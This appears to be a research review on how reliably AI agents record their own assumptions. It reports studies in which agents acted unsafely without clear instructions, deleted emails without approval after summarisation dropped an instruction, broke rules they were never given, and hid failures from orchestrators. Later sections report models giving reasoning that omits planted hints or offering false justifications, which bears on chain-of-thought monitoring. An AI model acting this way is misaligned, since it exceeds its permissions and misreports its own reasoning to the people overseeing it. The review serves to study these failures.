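# Assumption lists written by AI agents: how reliable they are and how outside analysis compares

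## What an assumption log records

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a code editor, a command line or a web browser. People give agents instructions in ordinary language and leave out details. Someone who asks for a login page rarely says how long a session should last, so the agent picks a length and continues working. An assumption log is the agent's own written list of such choices, which lets a person check them without redoing the work.

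Few researchers have studied these logs directly. The closest work is on assumptions in short programs that a model writes in one go, and the older ideas about which assumptions matter come from research on human planners. Both apply reasonably well to agents, with some adjustments.

### Four records of one run

An agent's run can leave four records, and the agent doesn't write all of them. The reasoning trace, also called the chain of thought, is the text the model writes while working towards an answer. The action log lists each tool call, such as opening a file or running a command, and its result. The final report is what the agent tells the user at the end. The assumption log is a separate document that the agent usually writes only when asked.

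Of these, only the action log comes from outside the model. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 90 studies, describes how the surrounding software produces this log, using recording code that developers wrap around the agent's functions or hooks that run whenever the agent calls a tool. According to *Agentic process evidence* (2026), a modern version of that software, often called the harness, also keeps the prompts, the chain of thought and the replies. But the model wrote the reasoning, so it is still the model's account of itself even when the harness stores it, whereas a test result in the same files is an observation.

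*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) draws on a public collection of 5,851 sessions in which developers used coding agents on their own projects. It treats 355,942 tool-call turns as the executed log and 53,576 turns of replies and thinking as the agent's narration. The log therefore has between six and seven tool-call turns for every turn of narration.

The reasoning trace a user sees may also not be the text the model wrote. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tells developers that the visible thinking is a summary, never the raw chain of thought, and that many of its models omit it by default. An earlier version of its guide, Anthropic's *extended thinking*, adds that a different model writes the summary, so a reviewer who searches it for assumptions is reading that second model's account of the reasoning.

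The action log is more trustworthy, but it records little about the agent's choices. It can show that an agent installed one library but not whether the agent considered another. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) makes the same point about decision records, where a label such as "selected tool A" preserves the outcome but omits the alternatives, the constraints and the evidence available at the time. The log also has no record of things the agent never did, so if nobody considered using a database, the log won't mention one.

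Researchers sometimes ask an agent to write down its choices. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (2026), an account of four attempts at autonomous research, reproduces one such instruction. The researchers told their coding agent to keep a session file listing the work it had finished, its decisions "including rationale", and the exact names of the files it had changed. This file is close to an assumption log, but it covers only what the agent identified as a decision.

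### What counts as an assumption

Wu (2026), in *AssumptionMiner*, gives an exact definition for code. Take a prompt p and the code c that a model writes in response. A proposition is an implicit assumption if it meets three conditions:

1. The prompt does not state it.
2. The code behaves as if it were true.
3. At least one alternative would also satisfy the prompt but would give meaningfully different code.

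The two versions count as "meaningfully different" if their observable behaviour differs on at least one input that the prompt does not rule out.

Wu's running example is the prompt "Implement a user authentication system that checks credentials and returns a session token." A typical model answers with less than a dozen lines of code that contain at least five assumptions.

| Point left open | What the code does | An alternative | What would differ |
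|---|---|---|---|
| Password hashing | Scrambles passwords with MD5, a weak method | bcrypt, a stronger one | The stored value of every password |
| Token format | Returns a plain random identifier with no expiry | A signed token that expires | Whether an old token stops working |
| Failure policy | Raises a bare exception after three failed attempts | A structured error or an HTTP status code | What the calling program receives |
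| Storage | Keeps sessions in memory | A database or a file | Whether sessions survive a restart |
| Lookup speed | Scans all entries one by one | An index | Running time |

The table also shows a weakness in the definition, because whether a difference is "observable" depends on who is looking and at what. A scan and an index return the same answer, so lookup speed meets the third condition only if running time counts as observable behaviour. In password hashing, MD5 and bcrypt produce different stored values, which is enough to meet Wu's condition, but a person logging in would notice no difference because the right password works and the wrong one fails with either. Code that uses MD5 can pass every functional test and still violate any modern security policy.

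Even short code can contain assumptions. In Wu's other example, the prompt asks for two numbers in a list that add up to a target. The model's seven-line answer involves four choices that the prompt leaves open: whether to return the numbers or their positions, what to do if several pairs fit, what to return if none does, and whether to use more memory to save time.

Wu had two developers independently judge whether 111 candidate assumptions proposed by GPT-4o were valid. They agreed on 110, and 109 survived the final review. This is encouraging evidence that people can apply the definition consistently, but Wu was one of the two developers. They were also judging an existing list, which tests whether its entries belong there but not whether any are missing.

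The second condition needs a wider reading for an agent, because its output may be a booking, a spreadsheet or a changed set of files. Thacker's 2024 blog post *assumptions_made* gives the example of a request for dinner reservations at a restaurant called Malone's next Friday. The request doesn't specify which branch to book, whether the children are coming or what time the family usually eats, so an agent that books a table has assumed an answer to each. An agent also makes assumptions about the state of the world, such as that the spreadsheet it found is the current version. In this wider sense, an assumption is anything the agent acted on as true that the task did not state and that could reasonably have been otherwise.

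### From a field to a record

Thacker proposed that models add a standard field called "assumptions_made" to their answers, either as structured data that other software could read or as a note at the end. Users could correct the entries. Thacker expected the field to be most useful between agents. If one agent passes its assumptions to another along with a result, the receiving agent can correct a wrong assumption or go back to the user before the error spreads. The suggested prompt asks the model to list "some assumptions", so it sets no standard for completeness.

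Wu's version is a structured record with a field for each thing a reviewer might want:

- a description of the assumption in plain language, and its category (input validation, data format, error policy, persistence, performance or security)
- the reason for the choice
- the realistic alternatives
- the lines of code it governs
- a confidence score between 0 and 1
- a severity rating of low, medium or high, which a person can override

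For the login system, one entry would record that the code hashes passwords with MD5, list bcrypt as an alternative and include the location of the hashing function. A developer who picks bcrypt can then have the software rewrite only that function.

Anyone can compare the description with the code, but neither the code nor the action log can confirm the stated reason for choosing MD5. The confidence score is the model's confidence rating for whether the assumption is present in the code, so a score of 0.95 on the MD5 entry would not mean that the user probably wanted MD5.

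The format comes from the architectural decision record, a short document in which software architects write down a design choice with its rationale, alternatives and consequences. Architects write these by hand, and only for major choices. Wu's records cover small, routine choices, which are too numerous to document by hand. Other designs, such as *LEDGER* (2026), also link an agent's claims to the evidence in its session.

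### Recall and precision

Two numbers describe how good a list is. Let R be the set of real assumptions in a piece of work and L the set of entries in the agent's log. Then:

recall = |L ∩ R| / |R|

precision = |L ∩ R| / |L|

Recall is the share of the real assumptions that appear in the log. Precision is the share of the log's entries that are real assumptions. Suppose the agent that built the login system lists the token format, the failure policy and the lookup speed, and adds that tokens expire after an hour. The code has no expiry, so the last entry is not a real assumption. The log contains three of the five real assumptions, so its recall is 3/5 = 0.60. Three of its four entries are real, so its precision is 3/4 = 0.75.

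Both figures depend on what counts as a match. An entry such as "the system handles passwords securely" falls in the same category as the MD5 assumption but doesn't name the actual decision. Wu scores lists both ways. The best combination of open models has an F1 score, which averages recall and precision, of 0.82 when matching the category is enough and 0.66 when an entry has to name the same decision as the reference.

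A user can check a log's precision by comparing each entry with the work, but checking its recall requires R, and a user who already had R would not need the log. Researchers measure recall by building a reference list for each test task, so any gaps in that list affect the recall figures. Recall is usually more important than precision. As Wu points out, a developer can quickly reject a spurious entry, while a missed assumption does more harm.

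### Why no list is exhaustive

A deeper problem with the set R is that it can never be written out in full. The computer scientist John McCarthy described this as the qualification problem in *Circumscription* (1980), using the example of crossing a river in a rowboat. The oars and rowlocks must be present, unbroken and the right fit for each other. You can keep adding conditions until the rule is almost impossible to apply, and "anyone will still be able to think of additional requirements".

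McCarthy illustrates this with a well-known puzzle about getting three missionaries and three cannibals across a river in a boat that holds two. A difficult listener keeps raising possibilities that the puzzle doesn't exclude. He suggests walking to a bridge and, when told there isn't one, proposes a helicopter. After hearing the intended solution, he objects that the boat might leak or that a sea monster might swallow it.

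People get past this problem by jumping to the conclusion that the boat is usable, since the known facts give no sign that anything prevents its use. McCarthy's circumscription expresses that jump in formal logic by treating the obstacles that follow from the known facts as the only ones there are. The conclusion is a conjecture that a single new fact, such as a leak, can overturn, whereas in ordinary deduction adding a fact never removes a conclusion.

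An agent constantly has to make the same jump. The login code depends on memory not running out, the library that generates its tokens working as advertised, nobody having tampered with the server, and an endless list of other conditions. The agent could cover them all with one entry, "nothing unusual will go wrong," but that entry would be useless because it applies to every program. The five assumptions in Wu's example therefore reflect a chosen level of detail, and a stricter reader could find a sixth.

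A log cannot contain every assumption, so it should count as complete if it contains the consequential ones, meaning those that, if reversed, would change the result in a way the user cares about.

### Which assumptions matter

Military planners had to make the same distinction. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993), from the American research institute RAND, sets out a method developed for the US Army that starts from an existing plan and works back to what it takes for granted. It calls an assumption important if negating it would lead to significant changes in the plan, and vulnerable if some plausible event could make it fail within the period the plan covers. Dewar's 2002 book of the same name replaced "important" with "load-bearing", which is clearer because the test has little to do with importance in the everyday sense. For example, the Army's plans assumed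 that it would fight alongside other nations' forces, and it had spent a great deal of money and effort preparing for that. But its operations would stay the same if it fought alone, so the assumption was not load-bearing. The assumption that American long-range weapons would be effective was load-bearing, because the whole concept behind the plans depended on it.

Whether an assumption is load-bearing is independent of whether it is vulnerable. In Dewar's example of a plan for a restaurant dinner, the guest's availability is always load-bearing, but it is vulnerable on a first date and fairly safe on a spouse's birthday. The dangerous assumption is the one nobody thinks to mention, such as that the guest likes seafood.

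Finding such assumptions takes work even when the planners are available to answer questions. For the Army project, the RAND team read the planning documents, interviewed their writers, and agreed with them on a list of 23 assumptions, eight of them implicit. Dewar and colleagues concede that it is impossible to know when you have found them all, and advise concentrating on the most important ones. Dewar also recommends showing the list to a newcomer and describing it as all the load-bearing assumptions the planners could think of, so that the newcomer feels free to add one that seems obvious. All of this is practitioners' advice, and according to the book, it is difficult to measure directly how many surprises the method has prevented.

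The meaning of "vulnerable" needs a small change for agents. Dewar had future events in mind, but an agent's assumptions are more often about what the user wants or what is true now. Such an assumption is more vulnerable the more likely it is that the user would have chosen differently or that the supposed fact is false. Wu's severity rating roughly indicates how load-bearing an assumption is, but the record has no field for vulnerability.

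The test quickly separates the login system's five assumptions. On a public website, using MD5 is load-bearing and vulnerable, because a breach would expose users' passwords and almost no site owner would choose it knowingly. Keeping sessions in memory is also both if the server ever restarts. Lookup speed hardly matters with fifty users. In a classroom demonstration that nobody will run twice, perhaps none of the five matters. The agent may not have been told which case applies. If it is the public website, the two consequential assumptions are MD5 hashing and in-memory session storage, and the log described earlier omits both despite its recall of 0.60.

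## How agents make assumptions without noticing or recording them

The log for the login system left out MD5 hashing and in-memory storage, and it doesn't show why. The agent may never have treated either one as a choice, it may have considered bcrypt in its reasoning without writing that down, or it may have made a note early on and lost it an hour later. The user sees the same gap in all three cases, but each needs a different fix.

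### Five stages from choice to user

An assumption reaches the user only if it gets through five stages:

1. The agent notices that the task leaves a choice open.
2. The agent can identify what it chose.
3. The agent writes the choice down.
4. The record survives until the end of the run.
5. The agent includes it in the final report.

"Notices" has a modest meaning here: the agent's reasoning treats the point as open. It implies nothing about awareness.

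Let p₁ be the share of real assumptions that pass the first stage, p₂ the share of those that pass the second, and so on. Then:

recall = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅

Each rate counts only the assumptions that passed the previous stage, so the formula holds even if the stages influence each other. A hypothetical agent that passes 80% of its assumptions at each of the five stages has a recall of 0.8⁵, or about 0.33. If it made 30 assumptions, it tells the user about roughly ten. Making one stage perfect raises recall only to 0.41. An agent that notices a tenth of its assumptions can't have a recall above 0.10, however carefully it records them.

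In practice, the stages don't always follow this order, because an agent that has to write a list at the end may reread its code and notice a choice it made without thinking. None of the studies below measures all five rates. Most measure something close to them, such as whether an agent asks a question or whether a summary keeps a user's instruction. The studies are mainly relevant to the first, third and fourth stages. The second stage depends on whether a model can identify what influenced its answer, and the fifth depends on what agents leave out when they report on their own work.

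### How a default gets in without a decision

A language model writes text one small piece at a time, each time picking a likely continuation of the text so far. It can therefore write the line that calls MD5 simply because similar lines follow similar code in its training data, without first listing the hashing methods or considering bcrypt in its reasoning. If it does, there is no rejected alternative to record, because the model didn't compare any options.

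*Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models would act from context alone, without a task description. The researchers took 400 moments from the middle of agents' runs in three simulated environments (household chores, school science and online shopping) and replaced the task description with "xxxx". The history, current observation and available actions stayed the same, and the prompt allowed the model to ask a question instead of acting. Five models gave ten responses at each moment. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol still acted in 81.3% of the household responses, 36.7% of the science responses and 94.6% of the shopping responses.

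Whether a model acted depended largely on whether its surroundings suggested a next step. For example, when an agent has just picked up a phone and walked to a closed safe, the obvious next step is to open the safe. In household situations like this, GPT-5.6 Sol acted in 99.7% of responses, compared with 28.9% when it still had to choose an object, a destination or some other part of the next step. Real instructions are rarely as empty as "xxxx", but if a model can continue without any goal, one unstated detail is unlikely to stop it.

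The habit may come from training. Liu and colleagues trained seven open models on recorded runs and found that, during training, the models' attention weights shifted from the task description towards the current observation. Attention weights are only a rough guide to what a model uses. The researchers got stronger evidence by substituting a new task for which the recorded action was wrong. In most settings, the models repeated that action more often as training went on. One model correctly restated that two phones belonged in the safe, then put the phone it was holding in a drawer. This may be because this kind of training rewards correctly predicting the next action, whether the model checked the task or just continued a familiar sequence.

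Agents that operate a desktop computer show a similar pattern. In *Just Do It!?*, Shayegani, Hines and colleagues (2025) call it execution-first bias, meaning that the agent works out how to do a task without considering whether it should. In one of their tasks, the user asks the agent to run the script that tidies a folder. The folder contains two scripts, and agents often guessed from the file names and ran one that deleted everything. The study tested nine models, now well out of date, on 30 ambiguous tasks like this. On average, they showed an intention to act on an unsafe guess 74.0% of the time and carried it out in full 42.6% of the time.

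### What agents do when information is missing

*How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (Wen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) studies deep research agents, which search the web and write long reports with citations. Three junior researchers used one such agent for two weeks and reworded their questions when an answer fell short. In 176 of 203 cases, the final question included information missing from the first, usually about scope (such as a period or a population), exact terminology or preferences for the answer. The team then removed the same kinds of information from questions in three research benchmarks and ran three agents on both versions.

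GPT-5.4 mini sorted each response by whether the agent asked the user for clarification, stated an assumption and continued, or showed no sign of recognising the gap. On a sample of 192 responses, the model's labels agreed closely with human labels (a Cohen's kappa of 0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). The results below are percentages of runs on questions from which every applicable kind of information had been removed.

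| Agent | Benchmark | Asked | Stated an assumption | No recognition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu-8B | ResearchQA | 0.2 | 12.6 | 87.2 |
| DR Tulu-8B | DeepResearch Bench | 1.0 | 51.0 | 48.0 |
| GPT-5.4 with tools | ResearchQA | 18.1 | 7.6 | 74.3 |
| GPT-5.4 with tools | DeepResearch Bench | 12.6 | 32.6 | 54.7 |
| Tongyi-DR | ResearchQA | 1.2 | 6.0 | 92.8 |
| Tongyi-DR | DeepResearch Bench | 2.0 | 18.0 | 80.0 |

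Across all the agents, benchmarks and kinds of removal, the share with no recognition ranged from 46.7% to 97.4%. This is the closest any of these experiments comes to measuring how often agents state their assumptions, but it isn't a recall figure, because an agent that states one assumption is counted as stating its assumptions even if the question had three gaps. "No recognition" also includes agents that noticed a gap but wrote nothing about it, so it combines failures at the first and third stages.

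The answers got much worse. DR Tulu's average score on ResearchQA fell from 0.79 to 0.29, but the cited documents supported its claims about as often as before, so a reader who checked only the citations would see little sign of the decline. In one case, when a question about inhaled tranexamic acid for bleeding after tonsil surgery no longer mentioned the surgery, the agent wrote mostly about bleeding from the lungs, and its score halved. Fewer of the agents' search terms also came from the user's question. In most cases, more came from outside the question, earlier searches and retrieved documents, which suggests that the agents filled the gap with what they had learned in training.

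Other gaps in instructions leave even less trace. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 48 practical computer tasks, each with one complete version and six incomplete ones. The incomplete versions made the goal, the context or the constraints (rules about permitted actions, access and approval) either ambiguous or missing. Five models ran every version three times in each of four harnesses, for a total of 20,160 runs. The evaluators scored completion (whether the agent finished the work) separately from compliance (whether it kept to the original constraints, including any that the instructions no longer mentioned), and counted a run as successful only if it achieved both.

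| Version | Completion (%) | Compliance (%) | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0 | 98.7 | 76.5 |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9 | 94.3 | 25.0 |
| Goal missing | 13.8 | 92.5 | 12.5 |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4 | 91.7 | 27.8 |
| Context missing | 21.0 | 91.9 | 19.4 |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3 | 46.6 | 33.7 |
| Constraints missing | 77.5 | 4.7 | 0.0 |

Averaged over ambiguous and missing constraints, compliance fell by 73.0 points and completion by only 2.1. When the constraints were missing, agents finished slightly more tasks than with complete instructions, and every finished run broke a rule. This is partly by design, since the environments contained restricted tools and an agent can't obey a rule it wasn't given. But it shows why assumptions about permission are hard to spot afterwards. An unclear goal usually makes the work fail, so the user finds out, whereas an agent that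 isn't told about a restriction assumes it may use whatever is available, and the finished file looks the same whether or not the agent broke a rule.

Asking would have exposed the gap, but agents seldom asked. Across the six incomplete versions, agents asked a clarifying question in 8.5% to 10.7% of runs on three of the harnesses and in 26.6% on the fourth. Huang and colleagues estimated that if every agent that asked then did as well as it had with complete instructions, success with missing constraints would rise from zero to only 3.2%.

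Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, tried to rate gaps by how much they matter. Their software has a model split a complete task into removable pieces of information and give each piece two scores of 0, 0.5 or 1. Criticality estimates whether the task would fail without the piece, and guessability estimates whether an agent could infer it from context. The two combine into one figure:

priority = criticality × (1 − guessability)

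A piece scores 1 if it is critical and impossible to guess, and 0 if it is unimportant or obvious. A model estimates these scores, so the researchers also removed the pieces and ran agents on the reduced tasks. They called a gap outcome-critical if every trial failed, divergent if some trials succeeded but the outcomes varied, and benign if every trial reached the same successful result. Of 233 reduced tasks set in a simulated software company, 146 were outcome-critical, 54 divergent and 15 benign. In the other 18, the removal had created a different but valid task. The software selects for damaging removals, so these proportions don't describe the gaps people leave in everyday requests.

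Pu and colleagues gave agents a tool for questioning a simulated user, and models differed widely in how often they used it. GPT-5.2 used it in 97% of trials on one set of tool-use tasks, while Gemini 3 Flash never used it on a set of programming tasks. Agents often made a confident but wrong assumption when they were given a vague phrase such as "the file", but sometimes noticed that something was missing when the detail was deleted entirely. In AM-Bench, however, missing information lowered success more than ambiguous information did. Both findings can hold, because an agent can easily notice that information is missing and still have no way to supply it.

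### Noticing a gap and proceeding anyway

The experiment with "xxxx" showed two behaviours that look alike from outside. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash took 960 actions in the shopping environment. In 920 of them, its output explicitly said that the task requirements were missing or unclear, but it acted anyway. A second model judged that all 920 actions depended on the missing goal. In another run, Qwen3.5-Plus noted that nobody had stated the goal and that it had just selected grey curtains. It took its own click as a sign that the user wanted grey, and bought them.

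GPT-5.6 Sol acknowledged the gap in only 1.4% of its shopping actions, but it may have noticed the gap more often than that. It returned a median of 106 characters of analysis per response, compared with 3,056 for DeepSeek, which left little room to mention a problem. This difference also makes the two models' rates hard to compare.

*Knowing but Not Showing* (2026), a study of question answering, compares how models judge whether a question is ambiguous with what they do when they simply have to answer it. Models could detect ambiguity to some extent, but this seldom led them to ask for clarification, and adding retrieved documents made them even less likely to ask. Some of the "no recognition" results in the deep research study may therefore come from agents that could have found the gap if something had prompted them to look for it. According to earlier work that *AgentAbstain* (2026)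 reviews, tool-using agents also tend to make up a missing value rather than ask for it.

The remedy depends on whether the agent noticed the gap. If it did, the information is already in its reasoning, and an instruction can change what it does next. In an experiment by Pu and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 266 questions when told that the user was sitting with it, waiting to answer them, and 124 over the same number of trials when told that the user was a busy executive. An instruction to write down every guess it made could plausibly work in the same way, though the experiment didn't test one.

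An agent that hasn't noticed a gap in a request can't record the assumption it made to fill it. Something else has to reveal the gap, such as a separate check of the request, an outside reader or different training. Liu and colleagues trained models with a penalty that applied when their predictions became less sensitive to a change of task. This modestly raised one small model's average success on unfamiliar types of task, from 42.5% to 47.6%. Shayegani and colleagues found that prompts to reflect before acting reduced unsafe guesses but left a substantial risk.

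A stated assumption can still be wrong. In the deep research study, runs in which the agent stated an assumption lost more quality than runs in which it recognized no gap, in three of the four conditions. Wen and colleagues suggest that the agents noticed mainly the larger gaps and could infer a plausible reading of the smaller ones. If that is right, the stated assumptions were often the ones the user most needed to correct, and the agents continued without waiting for a correction.

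### What summaries drop

A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When the window is nearly full on a long run, the harness has a model summarise the work so far, discards the original text and continues from the summary. This is called compaction. An assumption that the agent noted only in its reasoning is then lost to the agent unless the summary includes it. *Beyond Compaction* (2026) points out that the summary keeps what the summarising model judges important at that moment, which may not be what the agent needs later.

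The available measurements concern users' instructions, not agents' own assumptions. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion but not to act until told. In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction. Afterwards, it deleted emails without approval in 30 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had omitted the instruction to wait. In a larger test with several summarising methods, the summaries kept an average of 17% of such instructions.

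*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) found a similar loss with stronger models. Agents had to rebuild existing programs under three rules against cheating. On average, 0.92 of the three rules were missing from the first summary and 1.93 from the tenth, although the summarising prompt explicitly asked for constraints that should persist. Each summary draws on the one before, so a lost rule doesn't come back. The average loss per summary varied widely between models, with GPT-5.3-Codex losing 2.73 rules and Claude Opus 4.6 losing 0.51.

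In 44 real coding sessions between developers and an agent, 81% of the users' constraints survived the next summary. The much lower figure of 17% comes largely from smaller or older models and from instructions that the researchers inserted into long records, many of them stitched together from separate conversations on similar topics. For assumption logs, the kind of constraint lost matters more than the overall rate. Summaries dropped 6.2% of the requirements about what to build, but 35.9% of the instructions about how to work and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone. Salle and colleagues argue that the agent can recover the first kind by rereading its files, while the others exist only in the conversation.

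By the same reasoning, an agent's assumptions would only partly survive a summary. Afterwards, the agent can open the login code and see that it uses MD5, but the code won't show that MD5 was a choice, that the agent considered bcrypt or that it meant to check with the user. One method that Salle and colleagues tested removes the agent's earlier reasoning before the history goes to the summarising model, so the summary can't include an assumption recorded only in that reasoning. A log that the agent keeps in a file is safer, if the agent writes each entry before the history is summarised.

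Compaction, or summarising an agent's history, can also create assumptions. *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026) gives the example of a research agent whose harness summarised its history partway through a line of reasoning. The summary left out four facts that the agent had already verified, so the agent had to guess. A list of the choices in the original request wouldn't include these guesses.

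### What sub-agents never hear

In some systems, a main agent (the orchestrator) passes parts of a task to sub-agents. In the system that *AppSci-Bench* (2026) describes, the sub-agent that writes code receives only two pieces of free text from the orchestrator, and each call starts a new conversation. Files carry over, but the sub-agent doesn't receive anything else the orchestrator leaves out. It can therefore make its own assumption about a detail the user specified at the start, without knowing that the user did so.

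In 29 of 292 builds (9.9%), the orchestrator had a detail the work needed and never passed it on. That is a minimum, because the count excludes details it passed on too late. Most of the omissions occurred in compliance-review tasks, where the affected builds averaged a score of 0.18, compared with 0.44 for the rest. The gap may be partly due to harder builds having more details to pass on.

Information can also get lost on its way from a sub-agent back to the orchestrator. *Lost in Delegation* (2026) describes a sub-agent that couldn't open a World Bank page because the site blocks automated visitors. The sub-agent didn't report the failure to the orchestrator, which sent the same request again. Instructing sub-agents to report such failures helped only a little. If a sub-agent replaces the missing figure with an estimate and returns just a number, the orchestrator will treat the estimate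 as a fact, and its log will be wrong even if the orchestrator records everything it received.

A handover can also keep a point but weaken it. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) tests several ways this happens to restrictions. A shorter handover note may turn an order to stop into a caveat, and passing an unresolved approval to the next agent may turn somebody's duty into an optional check. An assumption could weaken in the same way, with "the user must confirm which branch to book" becoming "branch: the one in town".

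### When silence is reasonable

An agent can reasonably leave some assumptions unrecorded. Wu's seven-line program for finding two numbers in a list contained four open choices, so a run that changes dozens of files could easily contain hundreds. A log that listed them all would have excellent recall, but the user would probably stop reading long before the entry on password hashing. Many gaps in a request also have an obvious answer. Someone who emails in English to ask for a summary almost certainly wants it in English, and gains nothing from seeing that assumption recorded.

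LHAW's benign class gives this argument some support, since agents filled in the missing information in those tasks and succeeded every time. Agents also seem able to tell roughly which gaps matter. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.99 questions per trial when the gap was outcome-critical and the user was waiting to help, but 0.22 when the gap was benign and the user was busy. In the deep research study, removing a user's preferences usually did less damage than removing the scope or the technical terms.

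Pu and colleagues designed the priority formula for building tests, but it could also serve as a rule for which assumptions to record. In a login system for fifty users, lookup speed has a criticality of about 0, so the agent can leave it out of the log. Keeping sessions in memory on a public website might score 1 for criticality and 0.5 for guessability, which gives a priority of 0.5.

Guessability is the weak point because, when the same model fills a gap and rates how obvious its answer is, a strong habit will look like an obvious answer. An agent that always writes MD5 may rate the choice of hashing method as easy to guess, which brings the assumption's priority close to zero and keeps it out of the log. Repeated trials avoid this problem by comparing results with a known correct outcome, but an agent in the middle of a user's task has no such outcome. The case for leaving the formula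 aside is clearest for permissions. If an agent hasn't been shown a rule against an action, it seems obvious to the agent that no such rule exists, and in AM-Bench this assumption was wrong in every finished run where the constraints were missing.

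## Whether a model can tell what shaped its answer

An agent has to identify what it chose before it can write the choice down, and this is the second of the five stages. It can find the call to MD5 by rereading the login code, but to report why it used MD5, it needs information about the process that produced the code.

In *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?*, a philosophy paper about agents that assess their own conclusions, Agolli (2026) distinguishes between information a system contains, information it uses, and information available to its self-assessment. A system contains information if someone could recover it by examining the system's internal states. It uses the information if the information shapes which conclusions it reaches and keeps. The information is available to its self-assessment only if it shapes the system's judgments about those conclusions. Information can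 meet some of these conditions but not others, so an agent's habit of using MD5 could shape every login system it writes without influencing the list of assumptions it writes afterwards.

Several research groups have looked for this kind of gap in self-reports other than assumption logs. A self-report is any statement a model makes about its own reasoning, choices or actions. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it correctly represents what produced the answer.

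### Planting a hint

Researchers usually can't check a model's account of its answer because they don't know the true cause. Turpin and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* by supplying a cause themselves. In one test, they rearranged the worked examples in a prompt so that the correct option was always (A). The models then chose (A) more often on new questions, and their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern.

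Later versions of the experiment usually follow four steps:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a different answer, usually a wrong one.
3. Keep only the cases where the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Count how often the reasoning in those cases mentions the hint.

The result is a single rate:

mention rate = switched answers whose reasoning mentions the hint / all switched answers

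In April 2025, Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic ran this test on models trained to reason at length before answering. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it used the hint, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%. The researchers also rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched the hints. The Brazilian magazine Exame (2026) reported that the models often wrote false justifications for those answers instead of mentioning the hints.

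*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the test on 12 models with published weights, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint, for 35,856 hinted runs in total. The model switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 runs, and in 7,161 of those (69.7%) it acknowledged the hint in its reasoning. This rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models, and model size explained little of the difference.

DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice its earlier figure. Young suggests three reasons: the new hints were more explicit, the model may have changed since, and the judge accepted a broader range of acknowledgments. The choice of judge alone can change the results considerably, as the rates for the five kinds of hint that consist of added text show. In the first column of figures, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. In the second, software searched for telltale words and passed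 only unclear cases to a panel of three models.

| What the hint tells the model | Claude Sonnet 4 (%) | Word search, then panel (%) |
|---|---|---|
| It gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5 | 68.6 |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9 | 97.3 |
| Data attached to the question lists this answer | 69.9 | 60.4 |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7 | 80.6 |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 79.4 | 88.4 |

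With the professor hint, nearly all the reasoning passed the word search, but Claude Sonnet 4 classified only about half of it as relying on the professor. A model can mention the professor, work through the problem as if his opinion were irrelevant, and then agree with him. Wu's looser method of scoring assumption lists by category alone had a similar problem.

Models mentioned the hints much less often in their final answers than in their reasoning. A simple keyword count found an acknowledgment in about 87.5% of the reasoning traces but only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0%. The prompt asked only for one answer option, so it is unsurprising that short replies left out the professor, though Young describes this as suppression. Whatever the reason, a user who reads only the final answer would miss most of the acknowledgments.

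### The newest figures

Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, tested eleven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. They gave each model 60 graduate-level science questions that it could usually answer without help, and planted a wrong answer in the data around the question. Their measure is different from a mention rate:

excess = share of questions where the model takes the hint without mentioning it − share where it picks that option with no hint

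The excess ranged from 3 percentage points for GPT-OSS-120B and one other model to 38 points for GPT-5.5. These figures can't be compared with the 25% and 39% from 2025, because the denominator is now all questions instead of switched answers. A model that took the hint on only 3% of questions and never mentioned it would have a small excess but a mention rate of zero. The study also found that the models most easily swayed by hints weren't the ones that most often failed to mention them.

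The result changed when models had to do a calculation to follow the hint. In this harder version, the hint was a small sum, such as adding the positions of X and D in the alphabet (counting A as 0) and taking the remainder after division by four. Here, 23 + 3 = 26, which leaves a remainder of 2, or option C. Most models now followed the hint without showing the calculation about as often as chance would predict. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed many of these hints, but it almost always wrote out the calculation. The likely reason is that many models can't do such a sum in one step, so they have to write out the working. Dhoot and colleagues also raise the possibility that a model becomes less likely to follow a hint once it has to reason about it.

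The need to write out steps can't be the whole explanation, though. Some models could solve certain puzzles without writing anything down, and even on those they silently used the hint in no more than 30% of cases. Dhoot and colleagues suspect that training has made writing out the steps a habit. They also tested one open model, OLMo-3, at successive stages of training. After training on worked examples, it often derived the right answer, noted the conflict with the planted one and openly switched to the planted one. After further training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, it did this less often, but was more likely to rework its derivation until it reached the planted answer and present the result as its own.

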